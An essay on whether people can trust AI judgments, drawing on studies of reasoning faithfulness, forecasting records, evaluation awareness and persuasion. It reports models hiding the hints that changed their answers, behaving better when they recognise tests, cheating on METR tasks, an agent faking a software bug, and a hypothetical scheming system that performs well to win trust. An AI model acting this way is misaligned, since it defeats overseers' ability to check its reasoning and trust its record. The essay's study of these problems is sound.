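In 2025 Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. It gave them questions that included a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so length and apparent thoroughness were not signs of honesty. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans used a similar test with different hints. R1 acknowledged the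 hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, while a DeepSeek model without special training in reasoning did so 7 per cent of the time. Training in reasoning appears to help, but in both studies R1 often failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues found a related mismatch in 2026. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply, committing it to the option it had not preferred. In 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The word "BUT" was strongly active inside the model, though a reader of the argument would have had no sign of this.

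There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a guide to how it reached its answer. A person who multiplies two long numbers on paper needs the lines she writes, and a model that cannot solve a problem in one pass may likewise need its written steps. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish this case from those where the model doesn't need the steps in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). Text that the model needs for a calculation has to bear some relation to that calculation, whereas a remark about a hint isn't needed and can be left out. The sum of 36 and 59 was easy enough for the model to do without writing anything.

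Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows that what a model would say about its conduct can also affect that conduct. They trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, only on what it should write if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and asked for a progress report, without asking it to reflect. The training lowered the model's dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers suppressed 176 word patterns connected with ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

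On this evidence, a model's writing only weakly supports the claim that the model has faculties like ours. Experiments that change something inside a model give better evidence. They have found that some models use information in ways that partly resemble ours, but also use methods that people don't. Neither kind of evidence establishes the third step of Foley's argument, which requires a resemblance in the respects that matter for getting things right.

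### Why the usual cues fail

People who read a stranger's claim online look for signs that the source is reliable, and rarely ask whether its author's mind works like their own. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus considers five of these signs and argues that chatbots weaken or defeat each one.

| What readers go by | Why it helps with people | What goes wrong with a chatbot |
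|---|---|---|
| Authority | An established source has earned its standing. | The program has no concern for truth, so it cannot be an authority. |
| Style | People who write like physicists have usually learned some physics. | Training produces an expert's style whether or not the content is right. |
| Plausible content | A plausible claim that someone sincerely asserts is often good enough. | Readers can reject absurd claims, but nothing separates an assertion from a guess. |
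| Calibration (testing the source on what one already knows) | It would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out where one's own does. | Good answers on one topic are little guide to the next, and earlier questions can prompt false answers. |
| Sampling (comparing several sources) | Independent sources rarely make the same mistake. | Asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. |

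Magnus illustrates the fourth row with a thesis in the philosophy of science named after James, Rudner and Douglas, which only a few papers mention. ChatGPT at first answered that it had no information about the thesis. When he asked first about a well-known related argument, it gave a fairly good answer, and then several paragraphs on the thesis, many of them wrong. One answer credited the thesis to James, Popper and Lewis. Someone who had tested ChatGPT on the well-known argument would have trusted its wrong answers about the thesis.

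His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, and some are less typical of newer systems. He describes two lawyers who submitted invented court cases to a judge. ChatGPT had assured one of them that the cases were in legal databases, although it could not consult those databases. Many chatbots can now search for sources, and a reader can open the links. The third row is also partly out of date if models can show uncertainty in ways that match their accuracy. The point about sampling has held up better, because different models often make the same mistakes.

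Magnus's argument about authority depends on his claim that a chatbot has a model of discourse but no model of the world. This claim is probably too strong. He discusses a program trained only on records of the board game Othello that developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's knowledge of the game would be mixed up with everything else people have written, including Shakespeare's play. Yet in the experiment with France and China, one internal change produced consistent answers to four questions about a country, as we would expect if the model had a usable representation of that country. Mixed or incomplete knowledge is a good reason for caution, but it does not mean that a chatbot has no model of the world.

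### Reasoning that looks like a person's

With these cues weakened, users may instead judge a chatbot by how human it seems. It calls itself "I", answers follow-up questions and seems to understand. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues observe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the more people attribute human qualities to such a system, the more they tend to trust it. These users are in effect relying on a version of the similarity argument without checking its third step.

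Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that visible reasoning adds to this impression, because a text that introduces a first assumption, reconsiders it and reaches a conclusion has the form of human deliberation. On their account, this form makes it natural to hand over a judgment, and people do so when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. They do not claim that the form alone makes people defer, since we know that other people think and still don't let just anyone calculate a dose of medicine.

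Their paper is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, but some of the studies they cite are suggestive. In one, doctors saw explanations that contradicted established medical facts, and some concluded that the model must know something they did not. In another, on skin diseases, explanations made laypeople more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced doctors were better at resisting it. Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models for reasons. This recommendation seems too sweeping for users who can check the reasons. A mathematician reading a proof doesn't need to know how the model found it, because she can see whether each step follows. For a patient who can't check the reasoning, it may do little more than make the answer persuasive.

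### If a model has beliefs, must most of them be true?

Donald Davidson's work suggests an argument for trust that does not start from similar faculties. He asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language:

1. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and in what circumstances.
2. She cannot tell what the sentences mean without knowing what he believes, or what he believes without knowing what they mean.
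3. She gets started by assuming that he is mostly right, by her own standards, about what is going on around them. If he accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, she takes it to mean that it is raining.
4. If her translation made most of his beliefs false, she would have reason to think that she had mistranslated him.

This assumption is the principle of charity. Davidson thought it was unavoidable, because we cannot interpret someone as having beliefs at all without taking most of those beliefs to be true. Like Burge's principle about intelligible messages, it could cover a being with senses very different from ours. But it applies only to something that has beliefs, which Burge's principle does not require, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have them.

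On one view, language models resemble libraries more than speakers. Magnus quotes the psychologist Eunice Yiu and her co-authors, who class them with writing, print and libraries as technologies that pass information between people. Nobody applies charity to a library, because its books contradict one another. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend this view against the objection that models produce new sentences, since even a new sentence can get its meaning from the human writing behind it. But they think new names are a harder problem. Suppose a model defines a new kind of geometrical figure, names it, and uses the name for the rest of a paper. No human author ever used that name for that figure, so it is hard to see whose meaning the model is passing on.

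Lederman and Mahowald point out that the problem disappears if models have beliefs and intentions of their own. According to interpretationism, a theory of mind close to Davidson's approach, a system has beliefs and intentions if assuming that it does explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could then have them, and that the theory does not require consciousness.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that we should begin with plain observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question is normally a sign of knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and action involves intention, so they conclude that advanced language models have the full range of such states. They answer the objection that these models invent facts by pointing out that people also make things up and get things wrong,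 and they consider it a fallacy to dismiss a system as "just" a predictor of words. A critic can resist the first step, because we also say that a search engine answers questions, and few would infer that it has beliefs.

Davidson's argument faces difficulties with language models even if Cappelen and Dever are right. The interpreter has to know which sentences the speaker accepts. When a model changes its answer to suit the user, it is unclear which answer expresses its belief, and a model can write a flat-earther's speech as fluently as an astronomer's. The interpreter also has to connect the speaker's sentences with surroundings they share. A model trained only on text has never perceived those surroundings, although models that process images or search the web have some connection with current events.

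Charity is also a principle about beliefs, not about the answers a user reads. A speaker whose beliefs are mostly true can still say false things, out of politeness or to please. And the true beliefs that charity guarantees may be as mundane as those Fricker allows to all human beings. Suppose the visitor asks a language model where the nearest hospital is. If the model has beliefs, charity implies that most of them are true, including, no doubt, that hospitals treat the sick and that cities have streets. But the model could still be wrong about where the hospital is.

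## Judgments that cannot be scored

A cancer registry eventually shows whether a program that reads mammograms was right about a particular woman. But a hospital might ask an AI system whether to screen women more often, knowing that some would then be treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. Researchers can estimate how many lives more screening would save and how many needless operations it would cause, but they cannot look up how many needless operations are worth one life. Ethics and philosophy have no answer key either. For questions about the distant future, or the safety of an AI system nobody has built yet, the answer may come too late to be useful. The record-only view is least useful for judgments like these.

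### A contest with an answer key

Forecasters also make judgments that nobody can check at the time, but the outcomes are known within months. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars.

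Scoring can also reward honesty. Under the widely used Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference between the probability she stated and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If she believes the probability is q and states p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is lowest when p equals q, so she does best by reporting her actual belief. People's ratings of a language model's advice on ethics provide no comparable incentive for honesty.

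The Cup doesn't show that AI systems beat the best human forecasters, who may not have entered. Earlier in 2026, Metaculus, which runs the Cup, made a stricter comparison in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions. The bots' average score against the professionals was −1.25, where 0 would be a draw (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous comparison in 2025. The two teams are now hard to tell apart, although nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate to make the comparison.

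So people have good grounds to rely on these systems for questions that resolve in a few months, without having to decide whether the systems think as people do.

### Withholding trust

A strict defender of the record-only view would consult the bots about the price of oil but give no weight to any machine's conclusions about ethics. This position has the advantage of assuming no similarity between machines and people, or between questions with answers and questions without them.

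Human advisers have no scored record in ethics either. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some, they check whether a number goes up or down. In ordinary sciences, they can use experiments and mathematics. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of evaluating such work fairly weak, because disagreement is widespread and persistent.

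The hospital's ethics committee has no track record either, so someone who listens to it but ignores the machine needs another reason to treat the two differently. An obvious one is that the committee's members are like her. A person who takes moral advice from people but never from machines is therefore probably relying on the similarity argument, or something close to it. She might say instead that the committee's members are accountable for what they recommend. But when nobody can establish that a recommendation was wrong, accountability is less effective at weeding out bad advisers than it is in medicine.

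Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, replies more generally to the demand for a track record. People know many things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false traces of a past. Evolution did not select people for answering philosophical questions correctly, but they seem to have gained some ability to do so along with general intelligence, and perhaps an AI system could too. This is a reason to think that an AI system could become a good philosopher without ever having its philosophy scored, but it doesn't help the hospital find out whether the system it is consulting has become one.

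Withholding trust also has a downside when the subject is the safety of later AI systems. Carlsmith fears that AI systems will greatly speed up the development of more powerful ones while safety research still depends on a few slow human researchers. People who refuse all AI advice about safety would then have too little time to think.

### Carrying a record over to other questions

A less strict defender could argue that good results on questions whose answers can be checked are evidence about questions whose answers can't. Carlsmith describes a simple version for physics. If people can check problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a system on difficulty 1, test it on difficulty 2, and take the result as evidence about difficulty 3.

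Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan of this kind for philosophy, which the researcher Carl Shulman proposed:

1. Developers train several highly capable AI systems to reason by different rules. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories.
2. They score the systems on questions with answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting.
3. They put the unscorable questions to the systems that did best, and trust the answers.

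This plan requires the unscorable questions to resemble the scored ones, but it doesn't require the system to resemble a human. It is like Fricker's principle BP2, except that the system's past performance takes the place of mine. If certain ways of reasoning explain the system's success at forecasting and also lead to the truth in ethics, then its forecasting record is a reason to trust its ethical judgments. As with BP2, somebody has to find out whether these conditions hold.

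Long-range forecasts are also hard to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system built by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes it put the chance at 7 per cent. Nobody can score this answer for years, and even then a single outcome will be weak evidence of the system's skill. If a rival had said 15 per cent and infections didn't halve, the result would favour the system by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.93 / 0.85). A useful record of such forecasts would need many questions and many years.

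In the meantime, people have only the system's record on short-term questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, warned that human forecasters may learn habits from short-term questions that mislead them on long-term ones. One such habit is expecting change to be slower than their first guess, which works well for the next few months but may work badly for the next few decades. Metaculus put a version of this rule in the instructions for its bots, telling them to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A bot that follows this rule could do well in tournaments and still be badly wrong about 2050.

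Something like this may already have happened with forecasts about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved one. Some experts think these misses reflect one large error that affected many related questions, and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things have happened before, works badly for AI.

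Advice is also hard to score because it concerns what would happen if someone followed it. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing systems on the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they cannot do with decisions in a hospital.

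Ethical questions are even less like the scored ones. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reasoning well might only make a person's views more consistent, so that someone who starts from the wrong moral intuitions ends up consistently wrong. One proposed safeguard is to trust several systems where they agree, but language models often make the same errors, and a mistaken moral intuition they all shared would be especially hard to notice.

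The hospital can still make some use of a system's record by splitting its question into a forecast and a judgment. The number of cancers a new screening schedule would find is a forecast, and people can eventually score forecasts like it. A good record on such forecasts is some reason to trust the system's estimate of how many needless operations the schedule would lead to, but hardly any reason to accept its view of how many would be too many.

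### When the record itself misleads

Anyone who extends a system's record to judgments that cannot be scored assumes that the system will keep behaving as it did when people were scoring it. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested had risen during one training run. To see why this matters, suppose a model behaves acceptably 99 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 80 per cent of the time otherwise. Its developers give it the same 1,000 tests early and late in training.

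| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the model recognises | 200 | 900 |
| Acceptable behaviour in those tests | 198 | 891 |
| Acceptable behaviour in the other tests | 640 | 80 |
| Score | 83.8% | 97.1% |
| Acceptable behaviour outside tests | 80% | 80% |

The score rises by 13 points, but the model's behaviour outside tests has not improved. A model that is aware of a test may not behave differently, so the finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI does not establish that any score is misleading. But the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that this awareness can change behaviour. The questions in such tests may be familiar, but the record fails to carry over because the circumstances have changed.

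Records also depend on what people decide to count as success. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. The length of a task is how long a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026 METR got three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. Someone who wants to know how much useful work the model will do might reasonably prefer a different rule from someone who wants to know how capable it is.

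People could check the results of these tasks, but the record still depended on a judgment about what the tasks were for. Someone scoring a system's ethical advice would have to make that kind of judgment about every answer, using the same moral views she had wanted advice about.

Carlsmith worries most about a system that does well on questions people can check so that they will trust it on questions they cannot. This is one form of scheming, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A model that cheats on a single task is not necessarily scheming by this definition. But if a system is scheming, people can learn almost nothing from its good record about how it will behave when they cannot check. Carlsmith therefore wants researchers to find out what a system is trying to do, partly by examining its internal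 workings, before they generalise from its results.

### Reasoning as people would on reflection

Instead of the system's results, people could look at how it reasons. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), begins with the way philosophers extend a concept to unusual cases. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with a general principle, and revise either one until the two fit, which they call reaching reflective equilibrium. AI systems will often have to extend concepts such as honesty to situations that no person has faced. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, thinks people should want two things from them:

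1. Capability: the system is good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection.
2. Disposition: the system actually does that kind of philosophy, rather than some other kind it is also capable of.

He expects sufficiently advanced systems to become capable by default, and so thinks disposition is the larger problem.

Carlsmith calls this philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because some questions may have no objectively correct answer. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of extending our present moral practice to that case might lead to different verdicts, and we may care about extending it our way simply because it is ours.

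This gives similarity a role it did not have with mammograms. Whether a tumour was present did not depend on how anyone examined the image, so a program that examined images as a radiologist does would have been more trustworthy only if that method led to the right diagnosis. If what is right depends on what people would value on reflection, reflecting as they do is part of what makes a moral judgment correct. The similarity argument is then strongest on the questions where records are least useful. If moral truths are independent of what anyone values, however, human-like reflection is only one possible way to find them, and we have no known answers to check how well it works.

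Carlsmith's standard also resembles Foley and Zagzebski's test for a person's own beliefs, which is whether they would survive her careful reflection. If I trust my moral judgments because I expect them to pass this test, it would be inconsistent to refuse all trust to a system whose judgments I also expect to pass it. The system would need to resemble me in how it revises its views, but it could have a quite different short-term memory or a different way of adding 36 and 59.

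It is difficult to establish that a system's answer matches the one I would reach on reflection, because I have not carried out that reflection. Carlsmith suggests training systems on good examples of philosophical reasoning, studying how their views change when they are given the chance to reflect, and using whatever tools can reveal how they reason. Each of these yields evidence from some cases that people must then extend to others, so his approach still faces the problem of generalisation. He accepts that ethics may be uniquely hard in this respect. A researcher can test her way of judging long-range predictions on older ones that have since come true or failed, but nobody in ethics gets that kind of feedback.

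The standard also leaves open whose reflection counts, since two thoughtful people might reflect for years and still disagree about the pigs. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the question of whose values an AI system should serve. He assumes that the answer to each question is some human or group of humans, but does not try to settle either one further.

A system might also lack something that human reflection depends on. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that a being that has never felt pain could not fully understand why pain is bad. Current models do classify pointless agony as bad, presumably because people who had felt pain wrote their training text. Learning from such text may be enough for familiar cases, but it is harder to know whether it would be enough for deciding how much pain a new treatment is worth.

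Carlsmith does not think every AI system needs to pass this test before people use it. Philosophical mistakes are common and usually not disastrous. A system does not need subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill people or lie about its motives, and it can often ask when it is unsure. Its concept of honesty can even differ somewhat from ours, provided the two agree in the cases that matter.

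Manipulation worries Carlsmith more, because asking people whether they approve may not work. A highly capable system might be able to predict how people will respond to almost anything it says, so it would constantly have to judge where legitimate influence ends. Some of these situations could be too complicated to explain to a person. In others, the system might foresee that people will approve of one description and object to another, so its choice of words would determine their answer. Carlsmith would postpone questions such as how to govern the settlement of space until better systems can help with them, but people cannot postpone the question of manipulation, because they will be talking to capable systems throughout.

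### Wei Dai's worry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, doubts that AI systems will become good at philosophy at the same time as they become good at other things. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* he compares philosophy to the hands in pictures made by early image generators. The pictures were often impressive, but a hand might have four fingers or two thumbs. A later system could likewise be excellent at science and strangely bad at philosophy. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether people need to understand how philosophy makes progress before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future.

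If Dai is right, Shulman's plan would fail without anyone noticing. Anybody could spot a flawed picture by counting the fingers, but people have no comparable way to spot a bad philosophical argument from a system that is right about everything they can check. The system's success elsewhere would make them more inclined to believe the argument.

Carlsmith thinks current models are better at philosophy than most clever undergraduates, and Bentham's Bulldog places them above most undergraduates but below doctoral students. These assessments count against the idea that models lack philosophical ability altogether. They don't resolve Dai's worry, though, because they concern how well a model argues, and philosophers who argue equally well reach opposite conclusions.

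Another essay, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, raises a problem for Carlsmith's standard in particular. It starts from the fact that philosophers have not settled what values are. Every theory has flaws, so the most reasonable attitude at present seems to be confusion or uncertainty. The essay expresses doubt that people will get AI systems that are both aligned with them and highly competent at philosophy. A system that reasoned well would presumably be unsure about the foundations of the values its makers gave it, and its makers might have reason to want it to be less doubtful. A defender of Carlsmith could answer that thoughtful people also live by values whose foundations they cannot explain, and that uncertainty would not make systems unsafe if they resembled people in this way.

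### Judging the reasons for oneself

Trusting the system may seem unnecessary, since it can give its reasons and the hospital's staff can decide whether they are good. Mathematicians already do something like this when they check a proof without caring who or what produced it. In ethics, the staff would read the system's argument for less frequent screening and rely only on their own judgment of whether to accept its premises and whether the conclusion follows. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, just as a reader can appreciate a novel she could not have written.

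An argument's persuasiveness depends partly on who made it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because she doubts that he could have invented a story so detailed and consistent. If he were vastly more intelligent than she is, he could have invented it, and the same story would be much weaker evidence.

AI systems may already be in the position of the clever suspect. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

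Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a listener starts out 50 per cent confident in a conclusion. An ordinary speaker convinces her with 80 per cent of sound arguments and 20 per cent of unsound ones. If an argument from this speaker convinces her, her confidence should rise to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80 per cent. A more skilful persuader convinces her with 95 per cent of sound arguments and 75 per cent of unsound ones. If an argument from this persuader convinces her, her confidence should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or 56 per cent, even though the argument may feel just as compelling to her.

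The AI systems may have been more persuasive because their arguments were better. If so, the listener has less to worry about, since the two numbers in the example would not have risen together. The amount of money raised does not show whether this happened, because people may give for good or bad reasons. But it is unsafe to assume that the systems would have been less persuasive if they had argued the other side, and the experiment is a warning for ethics in particular. Eloquence does not affect a formal proof checker, which applies fixed rules, but a person weighing a moral premise has to rely on her own sense of what is plausible, and a skilful speaker can influence that.

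Some of the research Carlsmith suggests would help measure the problem. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see how often readers miss them. They could also have one AI system argue for an answer they know to be true and another for a false one, and see which persuades a judge who doesn't know the answer. The results would help estimate how often unsound arguments convince people, the crucial number in the example. Where readers do badly, criticism from a second system might help them. But Carlsmith notes that a large team of people with no training in physics probably still couldn't evaluate a new result in string theory, even with AI systems debating in front of them.

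A user can also take simpler precautions, such as writing down her own view before reading the system's, asking for the best case against its conclusion, and waiting a few days before acting. These make it less likely that eloquence alone will persuade her, but she cannot measure how well they work.

### Correct judgments that people would not reach

Anyone who trusts only human-like reasoning runs the opposite risk of rejecting correct conclusions because they seem alien. Human intuitions have known faults. Bentham's Bulldog mentions that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it, so the suffering of a million people hardly seems worse than that of a thousand. An AI system without this bias might recommend that the hospital spend less on a rare and frightening cancer and more on a common, unremarkable illness. The staff might find the recommendation cold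 and conclude, correctly, that the system does not reason as people do, but the recommendation might still be right.

Carlsmith's standard allows for this because it concerns what people would endorse after reflection, and he says explicitly that reflection can overturn present practice. People who eat meat without questioning it might come to believe that it is wrong. An ancient slave-owner who took advice only from those who reasoned as he did would have rejected advice to free his slaves, though he might have accepted it after enough reflection. Because he had not done that reflection, a wise adviser and a foolish one would both have seemed strange to him. A system that had reflected further than its users would seem strange to them for the same reason.

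Some correct judgments might also be beyond human reach, however long people reflected, because they depend on more considerations than anyone can hold in mind. Carlsmith's standard would exclude these judgments if there are moral truths independent of us. Otherwise it excludes nothing of value, because a verdict we could never endorse would not be right for us. People who disagree about the nature of ethics will therefore disagree about how serious the risk is.

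The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose following an unfamiliar recommendation brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong. It is worth following if its probability of being right exceeds L / (G + L). If G and L are equal, that threshold is 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90 per cent, and staff with no record to consult could hardly be that confident in a conclusion they would not have reached themselves.

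Whether a mistake can be undone makes a large difference to L. Carlsmith thinks that philosophical errors become catastrophic mainly when they lead people permanently down the wrong path. A hospital that changes its screening schedule on a machine's strange but interesting advice can watch what happens and change the schedule back. The hospital will still have no score for the advice, but its staff will have had time to reflect on it. People who followed similar advice about which values to build into a more powerful AI system might not be able to undo a mistake.
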